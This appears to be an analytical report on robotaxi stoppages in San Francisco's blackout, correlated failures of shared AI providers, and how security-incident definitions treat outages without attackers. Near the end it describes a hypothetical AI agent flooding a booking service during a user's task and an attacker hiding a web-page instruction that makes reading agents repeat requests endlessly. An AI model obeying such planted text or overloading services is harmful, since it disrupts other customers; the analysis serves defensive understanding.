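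The times below come from that filing, from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which reprints a San Francisco Chronicle article on the mayor's text messages.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo in the way and have to move it |
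| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the usual number |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire crew on its way to a burning building |
| 17:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the same car |
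| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives most of its reports of stuck cars |
| 20:24 | The co-chief executive tells Lurie that all the locations he reported are clear |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours, so the backlog probably doesn't explain the car at the substation.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of about two per car. Some accounts mistakenly count each stop as a separate car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports over a thousand stranded ones. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, because its count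 includes cars held up by ordinary traffic.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, though some of those cars had parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city has records of at least four. The city also identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One of the 42 left a public transport vehicle stuck for 41 minutes. These counts are probably low because emergency staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

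Waymo's emergency hotline was a second fallback, and it became overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. The city's own emergency number was receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day, so dispatchers had less time to wait. SFMTA notes that dispatchers had also failed to get an effective response from the hotline on 8 June 2025, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

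### How many requests 70 people can answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time, including the team that handles collisions and emergencies. They serve a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. The figure of 70 is the one usually given, but The Voice of San Francisco's phrase "cadre of about 70" makes it sound like the whole workforce. Waymo's figure dates from 17 February 2026, so the number on duty during the blackout may have been different.

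If each check takes 30 seconds, 70 people can clear 140 requests a minute, and above that rate the queue grows. If 200 requests arrived each minute, 600 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the newest request would wait more than four minutes. The 30 seconds is an assumption, because in a letter to a US senator, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo says only that the average request receives an answer in "a matter of seconds".

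But 140 a minute should have been enough, because even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place within a single hour and every car had asked for confirmation, only about 117 requests would have arrived each minute. Either San Francisco had far less help available than this calculation assumes, or the cars sent many requests that did not lead to a crossing. Waymo has not published the number of requests. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven driverless-vehicle companies it covered refused to say how often humans help their cars.

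Capacity was probably lower, because the same assistants serve Waymo's other cities and each can handle only the types of request they are certified for. A check at a crowded, chaotic junction may also take minutes. If 20 assistants were free and each check took two minutes, they could clear 10 requests a minute. With 30 arriving each minute, 600 cars would be waiting after half an hour, and the last would wait another hour for help.

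A company can make the delay worse by sorting requests poorly. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, had seen poor systems for ranking and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* he speculates that Waymo may have had the same problem. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that still cannot move because the one in front is waiting for help.

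Waymo plans its staffing from records of how often cars request help in each city at each time of day. This works as long as cars need help at different times. If 800 cars each need one 30-second check an hour, spread evenly, about seven people can handle the work. If all 800 request help at once and each needs an answer within two minutes, the company needs 200 people. Few companies would pay that many people to stand by in case of a blackout, so they have to reduce the number of requests or find extra staff quickly.

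### How a cautious rule became a hazard

Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment. For a single car, waiting a few seconds at a dark signal is a minor delay and may prevent a crash. When hundreds of cars wait, each one lengthens the delay for the others and may block the road. Testing one car at a time would not reveal these effects.

The checks also become less informative in a blackout, so the cars sent the most requests when the answers were least likely to change anything. An assistant can catch a working signal that the car has misread as dark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normally 1 signal in 10,000 is dark and the car misreads 1 working signal in 100,000. About 1 in 11 of its "dark" readings is then wrong, so a check is worthwhile. If a blackout darkens half the signals, only about 1 "dark" reading in 100,000 is wrong.

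Waymo says in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a human answers. At some dark traffic signals, however, the cars waited for an answer. If they had waited only for a set time and then proceeded as at any four-way stop, the queue of requests would not have held up traffic. But some cars would also have proceeded without a check when something unusual was happening at the junction, such as a police officer directing traffic.

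### Waymo's fixes and its critics

Waymo attributes the stoppages to a concentrated spike in requests. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo product director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the company admitted it had not performed well and promised to keep a line of communication open during large events.

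William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra human check. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo says it did not stop immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. But it could have refused new bookings while finishing the trips already under way.

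Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans with the city. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules.

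Telling cars about a blackout is a good remedy for the next one, but it does much less for an event that nobody has programmed the cars to recognise, because it reduces only one kind of request and adds no assistants. Waymo reports that its cars have 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is a strong safety record, but the figure is calculated over total miles driven, so it is little evidence of how the whole fleet behaves in an emergency.

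### Later robotaxi disruptions in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of an elevated ring road. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a passenger who read on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Some people spent nearly two hours in the cars, according to local media reports cited in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (The Standard, 2026). The police reported no injuries.

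An outside event prompted the requests in San Francisco, but the police in Wuhan blamed a failure in the system itself. Baidu had still not explained the cause when its cars returned to some outer districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and followed a rule to stop where they were. It also reports that a draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote help by themselves.

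Waymo had more trouble on the Fourth of July, when its electric cars sat in gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks until some ran out of charge in the road (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Clearing them took several hours. Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, so the scarce resource this time was people who could reach the cars through the same traffic jam.

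On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance because of the forecast, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). At least two cars still got stuck. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one that stopped in a flooded crossing and forced other drivers to go around it. This was a better response than in December, consistent with Koopman's argument for stopping early. However, Waymo's preparation relied on a forecast, which it wouldn't have before an earthquake.

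Routine cooperation with the city has improved less clearly. In spring 2026, San Francisco's emergency chief told federal regulators that she was seeing "backsliding", according to Jalopnik. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* that city traffic staff have spent an average of about 20 minutes on each call to Waymo about a stalled car since 2024. The fleet has meanwhile grown to more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, and San Francisco now fences robotaxis off from large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation.

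### Organisations that share a model or a provider

Waymo can recall all its cars, but hospitals, banks and law firms that use the same language model have no common manager, and many don't know who else depends on it. An outage can interrupt all of them at once. A faulty update can also worsen the answers they all get, as faults at Anthropic did for some users of its Claude models in 2025.

AI systems bought from different companies can still fail at the same time. ChatGPT failed in November 2025 because of a fault at Cloudflare, and any other service behind the same network could have failed with it. Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with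 four options, random errors would match a third of the time. A second company's model therefore protects less against wrong answers than it would if its errors were independent.

A second provider can help during an outage if it has room for the extra customers. Suppose provider A handles 60% of a market's requests and provider B handles 25%. If A fails and all its customers switch to B, B's load rises to 3.4 times its usual level. B may then fail as well, as Microsoft's remaining gateways did when traffic moved onto them. A customer that tests switching to B when no one else is switching learns little about what would happen if all of A's customers switched at once.

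#### Algorithmic monoculture

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field is planted with the same variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm even if nothing breaks.

In their model, two firms hire from the same group of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both firms share. All the rankings contain random errors, but the algorithm's are smaller. One firm hires its top choice, and the other then hires the highest-ranked remaining applicant on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's runner-up, based on the same list and the same errors. If they use separate evaluators, the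 second firm's list contains new information and may rank highly a good applicant whom the first evaluator underrated.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions on the errors, each firm makes better hires by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but the two firms together hire worse people than if both had used human evaluators. Neither firm can fix this alone, because going back to its human evaluator would make its own hires worse. The result applies when the algorithm is only somewhat more accurate than the human evaluators. If it is nearly perfect, both firms should use it.

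A similar choice arises with reliability. Suppose a shared provider fails on 0.1% of days, while ten hospitals running their own systems would each lose service on 1% of days. Every hospital has fewer outages with the shared provider. If one hospital's outage does 1 unit of harm, because neighbours can take its patients, the separate systems cause an average of 0.1 units of harm a day. If losing all ten at once does 200 units of harm, because no neighbour can help, the shared provider causes an average of 0.2. The better choice depends on whether losing all ten at once does much more harm than ten separate outages, which no hospital can tell from its own records alone.

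#### What customers lose in an AI outage

ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025. OpenAI said a routine operating system update had disconnected many of its servers from the network. Reports of such outages usually give the number of complaints and the hours of disruption, which do not measure how much work customers could not do.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just released news. Some investors evidently postponed or skipped trades, even though they could have read the news themselves. The study does not show that they lost money, and some may have avoided bad trades. Investors can also easily postpone a decision, whereas a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases cannot.

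The harm depends heavily on how long the outage lasts. A programmer who loses an assistant for ten minutes can do something else. After a day, deadlines pass, work builds up, and customers have to find out whether their manual procedures still work.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Many continuity plans say that staff will do the work by hand if the system fails. Suppose an insurer once had 50 people processing 1,000 claims a day, and now has 10 people supervising an AI system that processes the same number. Its plan may not have changed, but in an outage those 10 people can handle only 200 claims a day. A one-day outage leaves 800 claims unprocessed, and if the restored system can process only 100 extra claims a day, the backlog takes eight days to clear.

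The remaining staff may also be out of practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. Still, it suggests that experienced doctors can lose skill within months, even while doing the procedure regularly.

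Some organisations rely on other organisations for help when their systems fail. San Francisco's emergency chief complained that city workers had become "default roadside assistance" for Waymo. Firefighters can usually spare a few minutes to move a stalled car, but the blackout that stalled the cars also increased firefighters' calls by 58%. Waymo and the city agree that the company relies too much on emergency workers.

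Better technology can also reduce a fallback's capacity. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars need human help less and less often per mile and that its staffing will change accordingly. That is sensible for everyday requests, but suppose they fall by 90% and the company cuts its assistants by 90%. If a new event then makes as many cars need help as the blackout did, each remaining assistant will face ten times as many requests as during the blackout.

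## Whether a failure without an attacker counts as a security incident

When robotaxis blocked an ambulance and a fire crew in San Francisco, the city's dispatchers treated it as an emergency. Whether it was also a security incident depends on the definition. In many organisations that label determines which team investigates a failure, and in some industries it also determines whether a regulator learns of the failure within hours or not at all.

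### Protection from anything, or protection from enemies

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, opened his textbook *Security Engineering* by describing the subject as building systems that remain dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". On this view, security means preserving what people need from a system, whatever threatens it. Error includes the contractors' deletion of the FAA's files in 2023, and mischance includes the substation fire that stalled Waymo's cars.

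The security writer Bruce Schneier defines security more narrowly in *Beyond Fear* (2003), as "preventing adverse consequences from the intentional and unwarranted actions of others". He classes protection against unintended events as safety, so his definition excludes the deleted files and the fire.

An engineer can apply Anderson's definition as soon as a service stops, but must know why it stopped to apply Schneier's. When Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025, its engineers at first suspected an attack. Under Schneier's definition, the same outage would have seemed to be a security incident until they found that no attack had caused it.

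Schneier's wording is also ambiguous, because "intentional" can describe the act or the harm. A driver who parks across a fire exit, for example, intends the act but not the harm. The difference rarely matters for ordinary attacks such as burglary, where the attacker intends both, but it matters a great deal for the AI crawlers discussed below.

Anderson's definition has the opposite weakness. It covers almost every way a computer can fail, so "security incident" means little more than "incident". A hospital that applied it strictly would send its security analysts to examine a worn-out disk.

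Few official definitions turn on whether anyone meant harm. Most turn on whether someone acted without permission, or on how much damage followed.

### Four threat sources in the NIST guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies, and many companies use it too. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* divides threat sources into four types. The examples in the last column come from outages described earlier.

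| Threat source | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers | The malicious code in Optimizely's web tool |
| Accidental | Mistakes that users or administrators make in their everyday work | The files deleted before the 2023 ground stop |
| Structural | Equipment or software that fails through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions beyond expected limits | Microsoft's gateway servers |
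| Environmental | Disasters, and outside failures of power or telecommunications | The San Francisco blackout |

Different sources can produce the same event. In the guide's example, a server goes offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Assessors judge adversaries by their capability, intent and targeting, and the three non-adversarial sources by the range of their effects. They estimate the likelihood of a non-adversarial event from evidence such as past records.

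The four types fit real failures loosely. Microsoft says the conditions that broke its gateways were within normal operating limits, so that failure counts as structural only because processors and memory were exhausted. The environmental list includes bombing, which is deliberate. An epidemic that makes a hospital's patients unlike a model's training data does not clearly fit any type, because no equipment has failed and the hospital's power and telephones still work.

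None of this guidance requires intent. NIST's glossary page for *threat* collects definitions from many of the institute's publications, and most begin with "any circumstance or event". But the institute's definition of an incident is narrower. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines adverse events "regardless of cause" and gives power failures as an example, but it takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 federal law. Under that definition, an incident must jeopardise information or a system "without lawful authority", or violate or threaten to violate a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. All seven of the publication's examples of incidents involve an attacker.

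An agency that follows both documents can therefore list a power failure among its security risks and, when the power fails, correctly record that it has had no security incident.

The definition includes policy violations, which people can commit by mistake. An employee who copies confidential files to an unapproved service for convenience has caused an incident under this definition, even though they meant no harm.

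### The proposed US reporting rule

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has to write the detailed rule and published a proposal in April 2024. Organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health and transport, would have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

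The rule is not yet in force. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. What follows describes the 2024 proposal, and the final wording may differ.

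CISA (2024) defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" a system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information. An incident is reportable if it leads to any one of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations;
- a disruption of business or of the delivery of goods and services;
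- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier.

The proposal adds that the first three count "regardless of cause". As CISA arranges the definitions, this phrase applies only to events that are already cyber incidents, which must occur without lawful authority. The method of intrusion therefore makes no difference, but the rule does not cover all hazards because it excludes authorised mistakes.

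Cloudflare, several banking associations and an internet industry group asked the agency to limit reports to incidents with malicious intent. Lack of authority is a broader test, since it also covers an intruder who breaks in out of curiosity. The agency could not drop this test because it comes from the statute.

The proposal also excludes anything done in good faith at the specific request of a system's owner or operator. The agency's example is a contractor who, while working within the contract, unintentionally misconfigures a device and causes an outage. That is close to what the FAA says happened at El Dorado. Another example is an authorised break-in test that accidentally brings down a service. Workday's recovery exercise in November 2026 would probably be excluded for similar reasons.

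Whether a precautionary shutdown counts as a security incident depends on its cause. A company that switches off its systems to contain ransomware, malicious software that locks up data for money, must report the resulting disruption even though its own staff ordered the shutdown. Workday also locked its customers out as a precaution, but it was responding to its own mistake.

People often don't know the cause of a failure in the first days. Under the proposal, an organisation must report if it has a "reasonable belief" that someone may have acted without authority, even if it cannot yet prove it. It need not report once it is certain that nobody did. Microsoft's engineers found the fault in their gateways about eight hours after the outage began, well within 72 hours. Judging by the causes stated so far, most of the November outages would not have required a report.

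The omission follows from one of the agency's main purposes, which is to identify attackers' methods and warn the next victims. A report about a contractor's typing error does little to help with that. In its revised reporting form, which Mascellino describes, the agency asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider threat, none of which fits a faulty update.

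Most critics of the proposal want it to be even narrower. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes public meetings in June at which several participants said the proposal would overwhelm the agency with reports of little value. Officials made no promises but repeatedly asked for specific wording.

The FAA is a federal civilian agency and already has to report incidents. Under the definition Nelson and colleagues use, the ground stop would count as an incident only if the technician lacked authority or broke a law or policy. The technician was there to do that job, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether forcing the installation through broke a security procedure.

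### The all-hazards approach in European law

The European Union's NIS2 directive, which covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services, allows a failure without an attacker to count as an incident. It defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Organisations must report an incident if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to them, or considerable damage to others. Article 21 also requires security measures based on an "all-hazards approach", and the directive's introduction lists theft, fire, flood and power failures among the hazards.

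An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The early warning must say whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, so incidents without malice must be reported too.

Member states had to apply the directive from 18 October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully written it into national law.

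A 2024 regulation sets numerical thresholds for when cloud providers and some other digital services must report an incident. A cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if access is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its users in the Union or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. Planned effects of scheduled maintenance don't count. That exception would not have covered Microsoft's gateway failure, because the failure was unplanned, even though it happened while servers were out for planned maintenance.

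The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It defines an incident as an event "unplanned by the financial entity" that compromises the security of its systems and harms its data or services. This doesn't require an attacker, because DORA uses the NIS2 definition of security, which is the ability to resist "any event" that may compromise data or services. DORA also treats a cyber-attack as a malicious incident, which implies that incidents can be non-malicious.

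A financial firm has to report only major incidents, and malice can affect whether an incident counts as major. Suppose a faulty update stops a bank's payments for three hours and costs €150,000. The incident is major because it affects critical services and passes two thresholds, two hours of downtime and €100,000 in costs. If an intruder gets into the same critical systems and could cause a loss of data, that alone makes the incident major, even if payments never stop.

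#### Robustness and cybersecurity in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to be accurate, robust and secure, and covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. The robustness paragraph covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backups as one remedy. The cybersecurity paragraph covers unauthorised outsiders who try to change what the system does, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it adversarial examples. A failure caused by a blurred X-ray therefore falls under robustness, while one caused by a doctored X-ray falls under cybersecurity, although the hospital may need much the same fallback for both.

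When something goes wrong, the Act again uses a single category, the "serious incident", regardless of cause. It covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "irreversible" excludes many infrastructure disruptions. If an AI system that controls a city's water pumps shuts down for five hours and then recovers, the disruption is serious but, on an ordinary reading, not irreversible.

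The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

#### The texts compared

| Text | Does it require intent to harm? | Does an outage without an attacker qualify? | Who must hear of it, and how soon |
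|---|---|---|---|
| NIST on risk assessment | No | Yes, as a threat event | Nobody; it is guidance |
| Nelson and colleagues on incidents | No, but someone must lack authority or break a law or policy | Usually not | The guide sets no deadline; federal civilian agencies report to CISA |
| CISA's proposed rule (not in force) | No, but someone must lack lawful authority | Not if the organisation knows the cause was authorised work | CISA, within 72 hours |
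| NIS2 | No | Yes, if it is severe enough | National authority or response team, within 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| DORA | No | Yes, if it is major | Financial regulator, within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of noticing it |
| AI Act | No | Only if it causes one of the listed harms | Market surveillance authority, within 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |

These texts cover silent failures least well. When distribution shift makes a sepsis model miss patients, the service stays available, the records are intact and nobody has read them without authorization. A hospital could reasonably conclude that it has no incident under NIS2 or the US proposal. The AI Act can cover the case, but only after a patient has been seriously harmed and someone has linked the harm to the model.

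### A faulty update from a security vendor

In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software accidentally crashed its customers' computers. This was a security failure by Anderson's definition but not by Schneier's, which requires intent.

The US proposal would probably exclude an outage caused by a faulty software update. Customers had agreed to receive the updates, so the company that issued them is in much the same position as a contractor who misconfigures a device. However, CISA considers unauthorised access through a tampered update likely to be reportable, even with no sign of stolen data. A hospital would therefore probably have to report a tampered update that did no visible damage, but not a faulty one that shut down its wards' computers.

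Counting a tampered update as a security incident but not a faulty one makes sense for an agency that hunts attackers, because the tampered update may still be spreading when the worst damage from the faulty one is over. But incidents counted this way would be a badly incomplete record of what stops hospitals from working.

NIS2 would cover the faulty update but has a different weakness. Thousands of organisations would have to send their authorities an early warning within a day, while their technicians were still restarting machines by hand. These warnings would all describe a fault that the vendor had already explained in public.

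### AI crawlers that overload a website

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically, often to collect training data for AI models. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (April 2025), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used to serve images, videos and other media files had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated downloads.

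Crawlers cost more to serve than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but fetches rarely read pages from its central data centres, which costs more. People mostly read popular pages, while crawlers request the rarely read ones too. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive requests. If the two figures are comparable, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

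This load also uses up the spare capacity that a site needs for a surge. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. Crawlers had already reduced the capacity available for this surge, which filled some of Wikimedia's connections for about an hour and made pages load slowly for some readers.

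Smaller sites have gone down altogether. Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, complained in March 2025 of dozens of brief outages a week. He said the crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file in which a site states what automated programs may fetch, posed as ordinary browsers, and spread their requests over tens of thousands of addresses. Attackers disguise denial-of-service attacks in similar ways, so a site's operator can hardly tell from the traffic whether it comes from crawlers or an attacker.

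The definitions disagree about such an outage:

- By Anderson's it is a security failure, whatever the crawler's owner wanted.
- By Schneier's it depends on the ambiguous word. The owner intended the downloads, and the site did not want them, but nobody intended the outage.
- Among the four threat sources it has no natural place. The crawler's owner isn't trying to exploit the site's dependence on computers, and isn't making a mistake at work either.
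- Under the US proposal it depends on permission, which is unclear for pages that anyone may read. In 2022 a US appeals court found, in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, that collecting data from public pages probably does not break the federal anti-hacking law. Whether ignoring robots.txt changes that is a separate question.

The security definitions mostly cover only intent and accident, and leave out recklessness, in which someone knows that an action may do harm and goes ahead anyway. Criminal law has long placed such conduct between intent and accident. A crawler may at first overload a small site by accident, but an owner who disguises it after the site has blocked it knows that it is unwelcome, and probably knows why.

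### An AI agent that floods a service

AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other programs, can create the same load without anyone deciding to collect data in bulk. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find the cheapest night of the year at any of 2,000 hotels. That takes 730,000 price checks, or about four hours at 50 checks a second. If the booking service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 60, it now receives 110, and its queue grows until customers' requests time out.

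The traveller asked for a cheap room, and the agent was looking for one. Neither tried to make the service fail, so the failure was non-adversarial. The accidental category in the NIST guide is the closest fit, but it covers mistakes by users and administrators, and the traveller made no obvious mistake.

When classification depends on permission, the same technical event can count as an incident in one case and not in another. If a company's own agent, using access the company gave it, floods the company's database, the US proposal would treat this much like the contractor's error, and the company would have nothing to report. If a federal agency's agent does the same and exceeds a request limit in the acceptable-use policy, the agency has had an incident under the definition in Nelson and colleagues. The outcome therefore depends on whether a policy includes such a limit.

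DORA covers this case better. If a bank gives an agent a task and the agent causes an outage, the event is still unplanned, because the bank planned only the task.

An attacker could also cause this traffic indirectly, by hiding an instruction on a web page that makes any agent reading it repeat its price checks endlessly. The booking service would receive the same 110 requests a second. To discover the attack, someone would need the agent's records of what it had read, which usually belong to another company.

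### An attacker who only waits

Suppose someone learns that a company's servers have a defect that will make them fail at the next seasonal peak. This person wants the company to fail and bets that its share price will fall, but does nothing else. The servers then fail as predicted.

There was plenty of malice, but the servers would have failed on the same day without it. By Schneier's definition there was no harmful action to prevent. The US proposal does not apply either, because nobody exceeded their authority over the system, though other laws may cover the bet. Under NIS2 the outage counts if it is severe, but the company would correctly report the cause as accidental.

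The answer changes if the person who waits had a duty to act. An administrator who is responsible for repairing the defect, notices it and deliberately leaves it alone has attacked by omission. The NIST guide lists malicious insiders under adversarial sources and errors of omission under human mistakes, and this case has features of both. Investigators would find the same neglected repair if the administrator had merely been overworked.

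The answer changes again if an attacker exploits the failure. During the Outlook outage, Microsoft's tool for deleting malicious emails after delivery ran late. If someone had waited for such a delay to send malicious emails, the accident would have made their attack easier. An all-hazards report could put the accident and the attack under a single heading and lose the distinction. A rule limited to unauthorised acts would cover the emails but might exclude the outage that delayed their deletion.

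## What an attacker changes: chosen worst cases and chance

An organisation can measure the damage from accidents and attacks in the same units. Deciding how to spend a limited budget on protection is harder because an attacker, unlike a storm, looks for the site with the weakest defences.

### Expected loss and largest loss

Risk is probabilistic if it comes from events that strike by chance, whatever the defences are. It is strategic if it comes from someone who observes the defences and chooses where to strike. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, formulated both as problems of dividing a limited resource among sites. Suppose that a strike on site i causes a loss of L_i once the defender has spent d_i there, and that accidents hit the site with probability p_i. Against chance, the defender minimises the expected loss:

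Σ p_i · L_i(d_i)

Against an attacker, the defender minimises the largest loss left open:

max over i of L_i(d_i)

The expression for attacks contains no probabilities, because the attacker will strike wherever the loss is largest.

Suppose a defender protects two sites, with a possible loss of 100 at site A and 60 at site B. The defender has four units of budget, and each unit spent on a site cuts the possible loss there by 10. An accident happens at A with probability 0.1 and at B with probability 0.4.

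| Units at A | Units at B | Loss if A is hit | Loss if B is hit | Expected accident loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 | 20 | 18 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 90 | 30 | 21 | 90 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 40 | 24 | 80 |
| 3 | 1 | 70 | 50 | 27 | 70 |
| 4 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

Each unit of budget cuts the expected accident loss by 1 if spent at A and by 4 if spent at B. Against chance failures, the defender should spend all four units at B, which lowers the expected loss from 34 to 18 but leaves a worst case of 100. Against an attacker, the defender should spend all four at A. This lowers the worst case to 60 but reduces the expected accident loss only to 30.

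Golany and colleagues solved both problems for losses that fall in proportion to spending. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they do the most good, while the best policy against an attacker spreads them to reduce the possible damage at the most exposed site or sites. Four units are too few to show this spreading, because A remains the more exposed site until the last unit is spent. With ten units, a defender worried about accidents would spend six on B, which removes the possible loss there, and four on A. A defender worried about an attacker would spend seven on A and three on B, leaving a possible loss of 30 at each.

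Many organisations instead divide their budget in proportion to what each site could lose. Golany and colleagues point out that this is not the best answer to either problem. In the four-unit example, it would put 2.5 units at A and 1.5 at B, for an expected accident loss of 25.5 and a worst-case loss of 75. That may be a tolerable compromise.

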